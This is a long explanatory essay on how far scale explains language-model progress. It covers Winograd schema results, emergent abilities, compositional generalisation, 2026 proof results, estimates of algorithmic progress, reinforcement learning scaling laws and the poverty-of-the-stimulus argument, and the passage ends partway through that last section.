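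The scores then rose quickly. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (May 2019), Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues tested BERT, a Google transformer trained to fill in hidden words. They hid the pronoun in each sentence and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to the two candidates. BERT got 61.9 per cent of the standard 273 questions right. Further training on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences with a repeated noun hidden, and on about 1,300 easier pronoun questions, raised its score to 72.5 per cent. The previous best was 63.7 per cent.

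After further training on the easier questions alone, the larger of two versions of BERT scored 71.4 per cent and the smaller one 62.3. But the larger model's answers were inconsistent. About half of the sentences still make sense when the two names are swapped, which also changes the right answer. The model that scored 72.5 per cent changed its answer correctly in only 55 per cent of these cases.

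In November 2019, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues) reported a score of 90.1 per cent for RoBERTa, a model of the same kind as BERT. The researchers had paid people online to write tens of thousands of similar questions and trained RoBERTa on about 41,000 of them. Many of the new questions contained accidental clues. One asked which toys a monkey found "exciting", the balls it "loved" or the blocks it ignored. A program can answer this by matching the positive words "exciting" and "loved".

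The team looked for such clues by training very simple classifiers on RoBERTa's internal representation of each question, then removed the questions that the classifiers could usually answer. RoBERTa scored 79.1 per cent on the remaining questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. It scored 59.4 per cent when trained on only 800 questions. The team warned that high scores on the original test probably overstated how much common sense the models had.

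GPT-3 is better evidence because OpenAI had not trained it specifically on questions of this kind. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 got 88.3 per cent of the original test right without seeing any examples first. Part of the test was in its training text, but it scored only slightly lower on the rest. On *WinoGrande*, GPT-3 scored 77.7 per cent with some solved examples in its input, and OpenAI reported a score of 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023.

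### A moved goalpost or a bad test

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the challenge, wrote the 2022 review with Kocijan, Marcus and others. They conceded that language models had beaten the test. They also wrote that they had been wrong to assume a machine would need common sense to resolve these pronouns, so they did not accept the models' success as proof of common sense.

They gave the trophy as an example. The fact that a large object won't fit into a small container is equally useful for loading a van, following a film of someone packing, or programming a robot. A model trained to resolve pronouns may be able to use this fact only for pronouns.

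In 2012 Levesque and his co-authors offered the test as a measure of thinking. They wrote that using what we know was "the only explanation that makes sense" of people's ability to answer. Ten years later two of them said that passing the test showed little, so they seem to have changed their standard.

But other people had rejected the test before any machine came close to passing it, so their objections can't have been excuses made after machines succeeded. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later the researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than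 chance.

The test had flaws. A program could answer 37 of the 273 questions through simple associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program could choose the roof because people repair roofs much more often than trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that lax scoring, leftover clues and leaks from the training text explained much of the apparent progress. When they corrected for these problems, the models' scores fell significantly. However, they examined only models trained on labelled examples, so their study doesn't cover GPT-3's result.

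The simple associations alone can't explain the high scores. A program that got all 37 of those questions right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57 per cent. To reach 90 per cent it would need something more, though that could just be knowledge of subtler patterns in text.

The designers predicted that a large amount of text would not help much, and they were wrong. The flaw was in treating one narrow skill as a measure of common sense in general. Because of that flaw, the machines' score of 58 per cent in 2016 was weak evidence that they lacked common sense, just as 90 per cent is weak evidence that later machines have it.

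An earlier article, *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), also objected that the successful systems had not been shown to do other language tasks. OpenAI announced GPT-3 the following month, and it could translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies without special training in any of them. The 2022 review called for harder tests, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or doing a new task explained in words. Chatbots now do both every day, so the remaining argument is about how reliably.

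### Abilities that appear suddenly

If useful abilities come with scale, it matters whether anyone can predict them. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then improved rapidly. They called the abilities behind these jumps emergent. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives arithmetic with several digits, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. Also in 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities might appear unexpectedly too.

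Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵. If p rises steadily from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the share of correct answers goes from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. Counting only fully correct answers therefore makes an ability seem to appear from almost nothing, even though the share of correct digits has risen steadily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that measures such as the probability of the right token improve smoothly with scale, even on tasks where the share of exact answers jumps sharply.

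nost's essay suggests another possible cause. A larger model may be better at recognising which task a person wants done, as well as better at doing it. With some solved examples in its input, GPT-3 did about as well on most standard tasks as BERT-Large did after training on them, though BERT-Large was 500 times smaller. Some abilities that seemed to need a huge model were therefore already present in a much smaller one, and training brought them out. nost acknowledged that GPT-3 might also be far more capable than such tests could reveal.

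Researchers haven't settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models and compares them with the jumps in large ones. The results in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* also fit abrupt changes, but they cover too narrow a range of models to be conclusive. Some real jumps would be unsurprising. In Branwen's example of addition, a network that stopped memorising sums and started adding would quickly get much better at sums it hadn't seen.

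Both sides agree that the larger models can do things the smaller ones couldn't do reliably. Smooth improvement at getting individual digits right is also of little use to a bookkeeper, who needs the whole sum to be right. The dispute matters most for forecasting, where believers in scaling have done badly. Branwen wrote that he knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of the scale at which GPT-3's abilities would appear.

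### New combinations of familiar parts

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about John and Mary into an experiment. They invented a small language of 20,910 commands, each of which a neural network had to translate into a list of actions. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. They tried 180 designs of recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read.

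After training on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the others right. The researchers then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on every kind of command for walking, running and looking. A person who knows what "walk twice" means will understand "jump twice" straight away, but the best network got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. It got 88.4 per cent right when the training also included 32 different combinations with "jump".

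The networks could therefore generalise, but they needed many examples to learn what a person would get from one rule. Even a network that did well on "turn left" made odd errors, translating "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failing on the simpler "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued mainly that this task does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), many methods have since reached nearly perfect scores on it and on similar tests, but they rely on extra training examples or on special designs that nobody has shown to work more widely. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse, after further training on the task. Models improved with size when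 they learned from examples in their input, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni reported that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a standard transformer on a series of tiny invented languages, each with its own rules. In one, "fep" might mean a red disc and "fep blicket" three red discs, and the network had to work out what "kiki blicket" meant. They found that this training led to human-like results on new languages.

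In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reject this conclusion for three reasons. They found that the network struggled with rules only slightly different from those it had practised, and that it sometimes behaved unsystematically even on familiar kinds of rule. They also repeat Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that even if a network behaves systematically, that behaviour still needs an explanation. In a language with only four sentences, "a sees a", "a sees b", "b sees a" and "b sees b", a mind could store all four as a list and never make a mistake. But the list would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather than just three.

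In November 2026, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) reported a more precise failure. The researchers retrained Lake and Baroni's transformer, which scored 95.2 per cent on the usual test. They then gave it one rule that reversed the order of two items and another that kept the order. The network got every question wrong that used the reversing rule, the order-keeping rule and the reversing rule again, but it was right about 99 per cent of the time when asked for the two parts of the question separately. It mostly answered as though all three steps used the reversing rule.

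All these questions were within the range of lengths and rule types that the network was trained on, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation. A lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the cause either, because doubling the network's width added only 2.1 points to its score on the usual test. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that the variety of text used to train large language models may hide the same weakness in them. But they did not test one, and their small network was trained only on invented languages. Nobody knows how well people would do on these questions.

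Other recent experiments are more favourable to scaling, but only under certain conditions. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that more data and larger models were enough for an ordinary network to generalise to new combinations if the training examples covered enough of the possible tasks. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that such generalisation in vision models depended on the variety of the data rather than its quantity.

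*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) measured how size affects language models' ability to combine two skills they have already learned. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 17.0 per cent of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, and one with 32 billion solved 25.4 per cent. Without the right kind of two-step training examples, models of every size solved hardly any.

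Together, these experiments contradict the view that networks can only repeat combinations they have seen. They also support the weaker claim that a network may need training on many of the combinations even after it has learned the parts, while a person who knows the rule does not.

### Proofs, easy questions and office work

The strongest evidence for the ability claim now comes from mathematics. A model can't copy the proof of an open conjecture from its training text, because nobody has written one. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026),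 along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, came in November and was also found with AI. Google DeepMind followed in December with a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

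Test scores rose just as fast. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

nost's forecast that larger models would not be smart in any new way has clearly failed, since nothing in GPT-2 resembled this. Levesque thought that a larger store of text could not replace reasoning from newly given facts to a new conclusion, and a long proof requires a great deal of such reasoning. These systems had much more than next-word training behind them, so the credit does not all belong to prediction.

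Models that solve hard problems can still get easy ones wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Mistakes in seeing what was in a picture accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text.

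The fall to 86 per cent is less dramatic than it looks. Occasional slips could produce it even if the model didn't get any question wrong every time. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with random mistakes, will get five tries in a row right about 86 per cent of the time. The researchers had also built the test from questions that some model had already failed. But slips matter to anyone who relies on the answers, and a person with ordinary common sense would rarely make them on questions this easy.

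Epoch AI found a larger gap when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the results by hand. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

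On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the important findings and favoured their own output over better work by people. These are failures of judgement more than of logic, and no computer can check a judgement the way Lean checks a proof. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and new graduates might have similar faults. The same group has declared its hardest mathematics test saturated, but it would not yet hand over its own work to the models.

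### Whether the models understand

Marcus has long held that predicting words is different from comprehension. In 2024, his *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* reviewed an article in which he had argued that scaling would not be enough for general intelligence. He accepted that progress had been immense and that scale had helped. But he marked most of his earlier claims "still true", including that machines were a long way from genuinely understanding language, and he still expected AI to need a paradigm shift.

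He wrote this before the proofs of 2026, which are hard to reconcile with a low opinion of the models' mathematical ability. His complaint that deep learning systems often make stupid errors has held up better, and Kelly and colleagues have since measured how often the best systems still make them.

Others think the old doubts have been answered. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, some cognitive scientists, including Steven Piantadosi, now argue that systems like these provide the best available theories of human language, which Chomsky thought statistical models could not explain. Branwen asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it could continue every possible text as well as a person. Current models don't yet meet that condition, since they still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. Marcus's practical standard is a household robot that could interpret a wide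 variety of requests and carry them out safely.

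## How much of the progress is due to scale and how much to better methods

Developers still begin by training an AI model to predict the next word, but since 2012 they have added several other methods. Some researchers think the systems that proved open conjectures in 2026 owe their abilities mainly to these additions. If so, the success of large models supports the sufficiency claim much less than it seems to.

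### What researchers added

These are the main additions:

- Attention lets a network look directly at any earlier word when it processes a new one, instead of relying on a running summary of the text. Researchers first used it for translation in 2014, and the transformer of 2017 relies on it throughout.
- Data filtering removes text that would teach the model little, often with the help of another program trained to recognise useful pages.
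- In training on human preferences, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.
- Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards the model when a program confirms that it has solved a mathematics problem or written code that passes its tests.
- In long reasoning, the model writes out many steps, often trying and dropping several approaches, before it answers.
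- Tools let the model run code, search files or submit a proof to a checker such as Lean, and then use the result.

Attention and reinforcement learning count as simple in this debate because they contain no knowledge of a particular task. Filtering and preference training use human judgement, but mostly as examples and ratings rather than rules.

A new method can make up for a large difference in scale. In 2022 OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human preferences and reported that people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But the comparison mainly measured how well the models did what people asked, and the small model almost certainly knew less than GPT-3.

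Other methods depend on scale to work at all. Reinforcement learning is one, because a model that always fails earns no reward and so has nothing to learn from. A model that tries each problem 16 times will solve about 15 per cent of the problems at least once if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, but only about one problem in 60,000 if one attempt in a million does. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning started to work on language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough to earn some reward.

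### Converting methods into compute

Researchers compare better methods with more compute by expressing both in the same unit. If a new method reaches a given loss with half the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. In 2019, researchers could match AlexNet, an image recognition model from 2012, with 1/44 of its training compute, a gain of 44.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate for text. They collected the losses of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while the compute used grew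 about a million times. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for nearly three-fifths of the combined increase. In a separate calculation, scale accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in prediction.

These figures are much less certain than they look. Ho and colleagues did not measure the 22,000-fold gain directly, because nobody had trained the older kinds of model with anything close to modern amounts of compute. New methods and increases in compute also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Nor could the researchers use their formula to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

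In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho acknowledged that his earlier work had treated all developers as equally skilled at any given time, and that correcting this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. His new best guess, which includes the training done after pretraining, was a tenfold efficiency gain every year, with a likely range from 2 to 50. But he found such a high rate hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

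Better data could explain part of this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 collection chose pages with a classifier trained to predict which ones would improve a model. On ten fairly easy tests, switching to the newer data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching to the newer design helped only as much as using 3.7 times. Both changes together were equivalent to about 15 times the compute, well short of the 44 times expected if the gains multiplied.

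Patel and Han think work on design mattered, mainly because it made very large training runs possible, since a design that works on one machine can break down on thousands. An experiment with small models would not measure that benefit. Small models may also benefit more from careful filtering of training data, because they have less room for useless material.

### Methods that work better at scale

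Ho's other explanation is that some methods save more compute the more compute is used. Suppose that models trained with an old method and a new one have the same avoidable error at one unit of compute. Halving that error takes 100 times as much compute with the old method but only 10 times as much with the new one, so the gain from the new method is 10. Halving the error again takes 10,000 units in total with the old method and 100 with the new one, so the gain is now 100. The gain has grown only because people trained larger models, since nobody improved the new method in the meantime.

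There is then no natural way to divide the credit, because the split depends on which change comes first. Suppose a company moves from the old method with one unit of compute to the new method with 100 units, and its error halves twice. If it adds the compute first, the compute halves the error once and the new method halves it again. If it changes the method first, the error stays the same until it adds the compute, which then halves it twice. Ho and colleagues got their range of 60 to 95 per cent by averaging over different orders. In this example, their approach would give three-quarters of the credit to compute and one-quarter to the method.

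Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for methods of this kind by testing the main changes to language models one at a time. Most changes to the transformer since 2017, such as new ways of representing word order, gave less than a twofold gain, and the gain was about the same at every scale tested.

The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew as the target loss fell. The previous standard design, a recurrent network called the LSTM (long short-term memory), needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. This fits Cagnetta and colleagues' emphasis on distant words, since attention retains information about them better than a recurrent network's running summary does.

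Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The total gain over the LSTM came to about 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| All the other changes | 2.6 |

Because gains multiply, researchers use logarithms to compare their shares. Measured this way, the first two account for 88 per cent of the total. Both gains grow with the amount of computation, and with only 10¹⁶ operations the total gain might be about 20-fold.

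If this is right, a decade of apparently rapid invention consisted largely of one new architecture and one correction to a formula, both of which became more valuable as budgets grew. But Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the result depends on extending a line by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in its slope would greatly change the total. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might do better than the line suggests. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test changes in the data.

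Their analysis also shows that any yearly rate of progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. A mixture of experts is a network with many sections, only a few of which work on each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this makes a transformer twice as efficient at every scale. If a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer each year and changes nothing else, its efficiency gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so the yearly rate of progress is zero. Its gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year. Both rates are correct, but the developer can use only the first to judge whether this year's method is better than last year's.

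Hestness and colleagues usually found that a better network lowered the learning curve without making it steeper, and many researchers came to treat this as a rule. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. The team made a transformer deeper during training, so its early steps used a shallower network and less compute. An ordinary transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match it at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹, and the team projects 2.7 times at 10²⁵. They tested their curve by training a model with eight times the largest amount of compute used to fit it, and its loss matched their prediction.

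This affects forecasts of what happens once AI does most AI research. Some people expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own methods while the supply of computers hardly grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent methods make this less likely. In an example with made-up numbers, a mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. Someone who measures the gain after years of growth in compute will report 4-fold, even though researchers whose compute stayed fixed after the discovery would have gained only 1.1-fold.

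Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months or every year, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the company reports a gain of about 3. To remove the effect of the larger budget, it should try the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the proper gain is 2.5. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

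### Scaling the newer methods

Several of the newer methods have their own scaling curves. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first widely used model trained to reason at length. On a qualifying examination for the US mathematical olympiad, it got 74 per cent of the questions right with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, scored 12 per cent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised o1's score to 83 per cent, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 per cent.

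A reasoning model's score tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor. Pretraining follows a similar pattern, but a reasoning model must repeat the extra computation for every question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

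Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar law in reinforcement learning. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the share of new problems the models solved. The results fitted an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R the share of problems solved and R₀ the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the share approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, four times C_mid brings 80 per cent of the gain and nine times C_mid brings 90 per cent.

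The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in one run and closely predicted the next 50,000. That is a much shorter forecast than OpenAI's for GPT-4. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested such forecasts on several kinds of task and found that in mathematics they were highly reliable up to twice the compute, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

The ceiling depended on the method. One early version of the training had a ceiling of 0.52, and it was distorted by small rounding differences between the software that generated answers and the software that learned from them. Storing more digits in the last step of the calculation raised the ceiling to 0.61. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of extra compute would have taken the earlier version past 0.52. Some methods that led when compute was limited fell behind when there was more of it.

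This is a problem for the view that better methods only achieve, with less compute, what scale would achieve anyway. But the fix contained no theory of mathematics or of thought, and the team's best recipe combined only existing techniques. A larger pretrained model also helped a great deal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised) reports that the largest model in these experiments matched a smaller one after a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

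The Chinese company ByteDance extended the search for scaling laws to agents, models that use tools to work on a task for hours. Its benchmark, *EdgeBench* (2026), has 134 tasks, such as speeding up a large program, building a proof in Lean or reconstructing a gravitational wave from detector readings. Human experts needed 57 hours per task on average. An agent could test its work any number of times and submit it to a hidden judge for feedback. The agent's parameters did not change, so it could learn only by keeping files, notes and a record of what it had tried.

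The average of the agents' best scores so far followed almost the same S-shaped curve when plotted against hours of work instead of compute. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the five models tested over the full 12 hours, averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within about a point. Progress on individual tasks was much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

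ByteDance calls the fit remarkably precise, but a close fit is less surprising when a best score can only rise and averaging 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. A more informative test on 17 tasks compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points and the best short run averaged 36.1, so the agent was using its experience and not just getting more chances to be lucky.

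ByteDance found that the improvement an agent made in two hours, measured on 18 tasks, had doubled about every three months since September 2025. It did not try to find out how much of this came from larger models, more reinforcement learning or better training methods, so the result measures only the overall rate of improvement.

### Whether it is all still scaling

Dario Amodei considers reinforcement learning part of the same scaling hypothesis as pretraining, with a second objective. OpenAI's recent history gives him some support. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months its models improved through the later stages of training, as the company stopped scaling pretraining and put more and more compute into reinforcement learning. However, someone first had to work out how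 to train a model to reason at length, and a thousand times more pretraining might not have produced the same result.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) allows for such inventions. He recommends search and learning because both can use practically any amount of computation, and he wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complicated details of the world. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers fits that description well because the model finds its own way to solve the problems. Preference training fits less well because its results depend on what people like. Sutton's lesson is therefore weaker than the sufficiency claim, since it leaves room for progress to need many more ideas, as long as they are general.

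The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human design had only moved elsewhere. People had built an assumption about position into convolutional networks, designed a suitable network for each kind of problem, and assembled and labelled the training sets. Where they had left something out, the networks made mistakes. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a system requires, including this human effort.

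Part of his argument has weakened since 2019. Vision transformers do without that built-in assumption, and researchers no longer need a new network for each problem. But his point about training sets looks stronger now. Ho reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Somebody has to decide what makes a good spreadsheet or a sound legal memo before training can reward a model for producing one.

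Gary Marcus thinks the tools around the model matter most. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he gives that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and attributes its success to the conventional software around the model. He describes this software as a large set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points, inside a loop that always runs the same way. He calls such systems neurosymbolic, meaning that they combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and he puts AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, in the same class. Sutton disagrees, and told *Nature* that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

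Marcus deserves credit for writing in 2012 that the most powerful systems combined deep learning with other methods, which is also true of many of the best systems of 2026. He doesn't give the comparison needed to support his stronger claim, that Claude Code is better because of its symbols and not because of scaling. The same rules wrapped around GPT-2 would have been useless. A proof checker such as Lean also differs from the symbolic knowledge that Lenat hoped to enter by hand. Lean can check whether each step of a proof follows, but the network has to learn which step to try next.

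Ilya Sutskever's view is harder to classify. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said companies had liked scaling up pretraining because it was a low-risk investment, whereas research may not produce a better model.

He also doubted that scaling up reinforcement learning would make up for the models' poor generalisation. He suspected that developers often chose what to train on based on the tests they wanted their models to pass. He compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who practises for 100 and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thought current models were like the first. This would explain why a model can do very well on a test and then reintroduce a bug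 it had just fixed. It would also mean that smooth curves like those of Khatri and colleagues, which measure performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, could continue without the model getting much better at anything else.

### An experiment that would help

Commercial developers change their methods, data and compute together, so their results can't show how much each contributed. A better experiment would train models with the methods of, say, 2012, 2017, 2020 and 2026 on the same wide range of compute budgets. The researchers would tune the settings separately for each method, as Chen and colleagues did for their architectures, and publish forecasts from the smaller runs before starting the largest. They would have to test reasoning and practical work as well as loss. Scale would deserve most of the credit if the old methods kept improving towards the same abilities,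 even if they needed more compute, but if they levelled off early, the new ideas were indispensable.

The extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues can be tested. It implies that an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations would do only about as well as a transformer trained with 2023 methods and about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Many companies could now afford the LSTM run, which would take roughly a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-3.

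To test Marcus's claim, researchers could instead give models of several sizes the same tasks with and without code, proof checkers and hand-written control rules. He would be right if removing these kept hurting performance however large the model was, while a gap that shrank as models grew would favour Sutton. To test Brooks's argument, they would also have to record how many hours people spent choosing data and designing practice tasks, and see how much a model could improve with that work held fixed.

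To test Sutskever's doubt, researchers would train a model with reinforcement learning on one group of tasks, increase the compute step by step, and measure performance on unrelated tasks that played no part in designing the training. He would expect scores on the unrelated tasks to rise much more slowly than scores on the trained tasks.

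## How much data learning needs and what limits further scaling

Two older objections to scaling remain despite better methods and bigger budgets. Machines need far more data than people do to learn, as Roger Moore complained of speech recognisers, and each further gain costs more than the last. Developers have mostly worked around these problems by collecting more text and spending more money.

### The poverty of the stimulus

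Noam Chomsky made the best-known version of the first objection, which he called the poverty of the stimulus. He argued that children know more about grammar than a general-purpose learner could learn from the speech they hear, so they must be born with some of that knowledge.

Chomsky's standard example is how English speakers form questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child could explain this by a rule about word order (move the first "is" to the front) or by a rule about structure (move the "is" of the main clause). Both rules work for short sentences, but the word-order rule turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Chomsky thought that many people hardly ever hear a question that shows which rule is right, yet everybody learns the structural one. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children aged three to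 five ask a doll such questions. The children made many mistakes, but never the one that the word-order rule predicts.

Critics doubted that the evidence was so scarce. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz found decisive examples in ordinary text without much trouble. Julie Legate and Charles Yang then searched recorded conversations with children and found that fewer than one question in a thousand was decisive, which they considered too few to learn from.

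A theorem E. Mark Gold published in 1967 seemed to make the problem worse. Suppose a language consists of strings of the letter a, and a learner hears only correct strings. The longest so far is "aaa". The language might stop at three letters, or it might allow strings of any length. If the learner guesses "any length" and is wrong, no correct string will reveal the mistake. If the learner always guesses the shortest possible limit and the language has no limit, the learner will keep changing its guess forever. No method succeeds on every such language, so a learner has to rule some out in advance.

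But Gold required the learner to succeed whatever order the strings came in, and a learner who uses probabilities can do better. If speakers of the unlimited language used more than three letters half the time, the chance of hearing 20 strings in a row without a longer one would be about one in a million. The learner can therefore treat the absence of longer strings as evidence that the language is limited. This answers the claim that learning from correct examples alone is impossible in principle, but it doesn't show how many examples are needed.

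### A child's share and a model's

Alex Warstadt and colleagues estimated in their 2023 call for papers for the BabyLM competition that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on more than 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. That is over 100,000 times the 100 million words usually assumed for a child.

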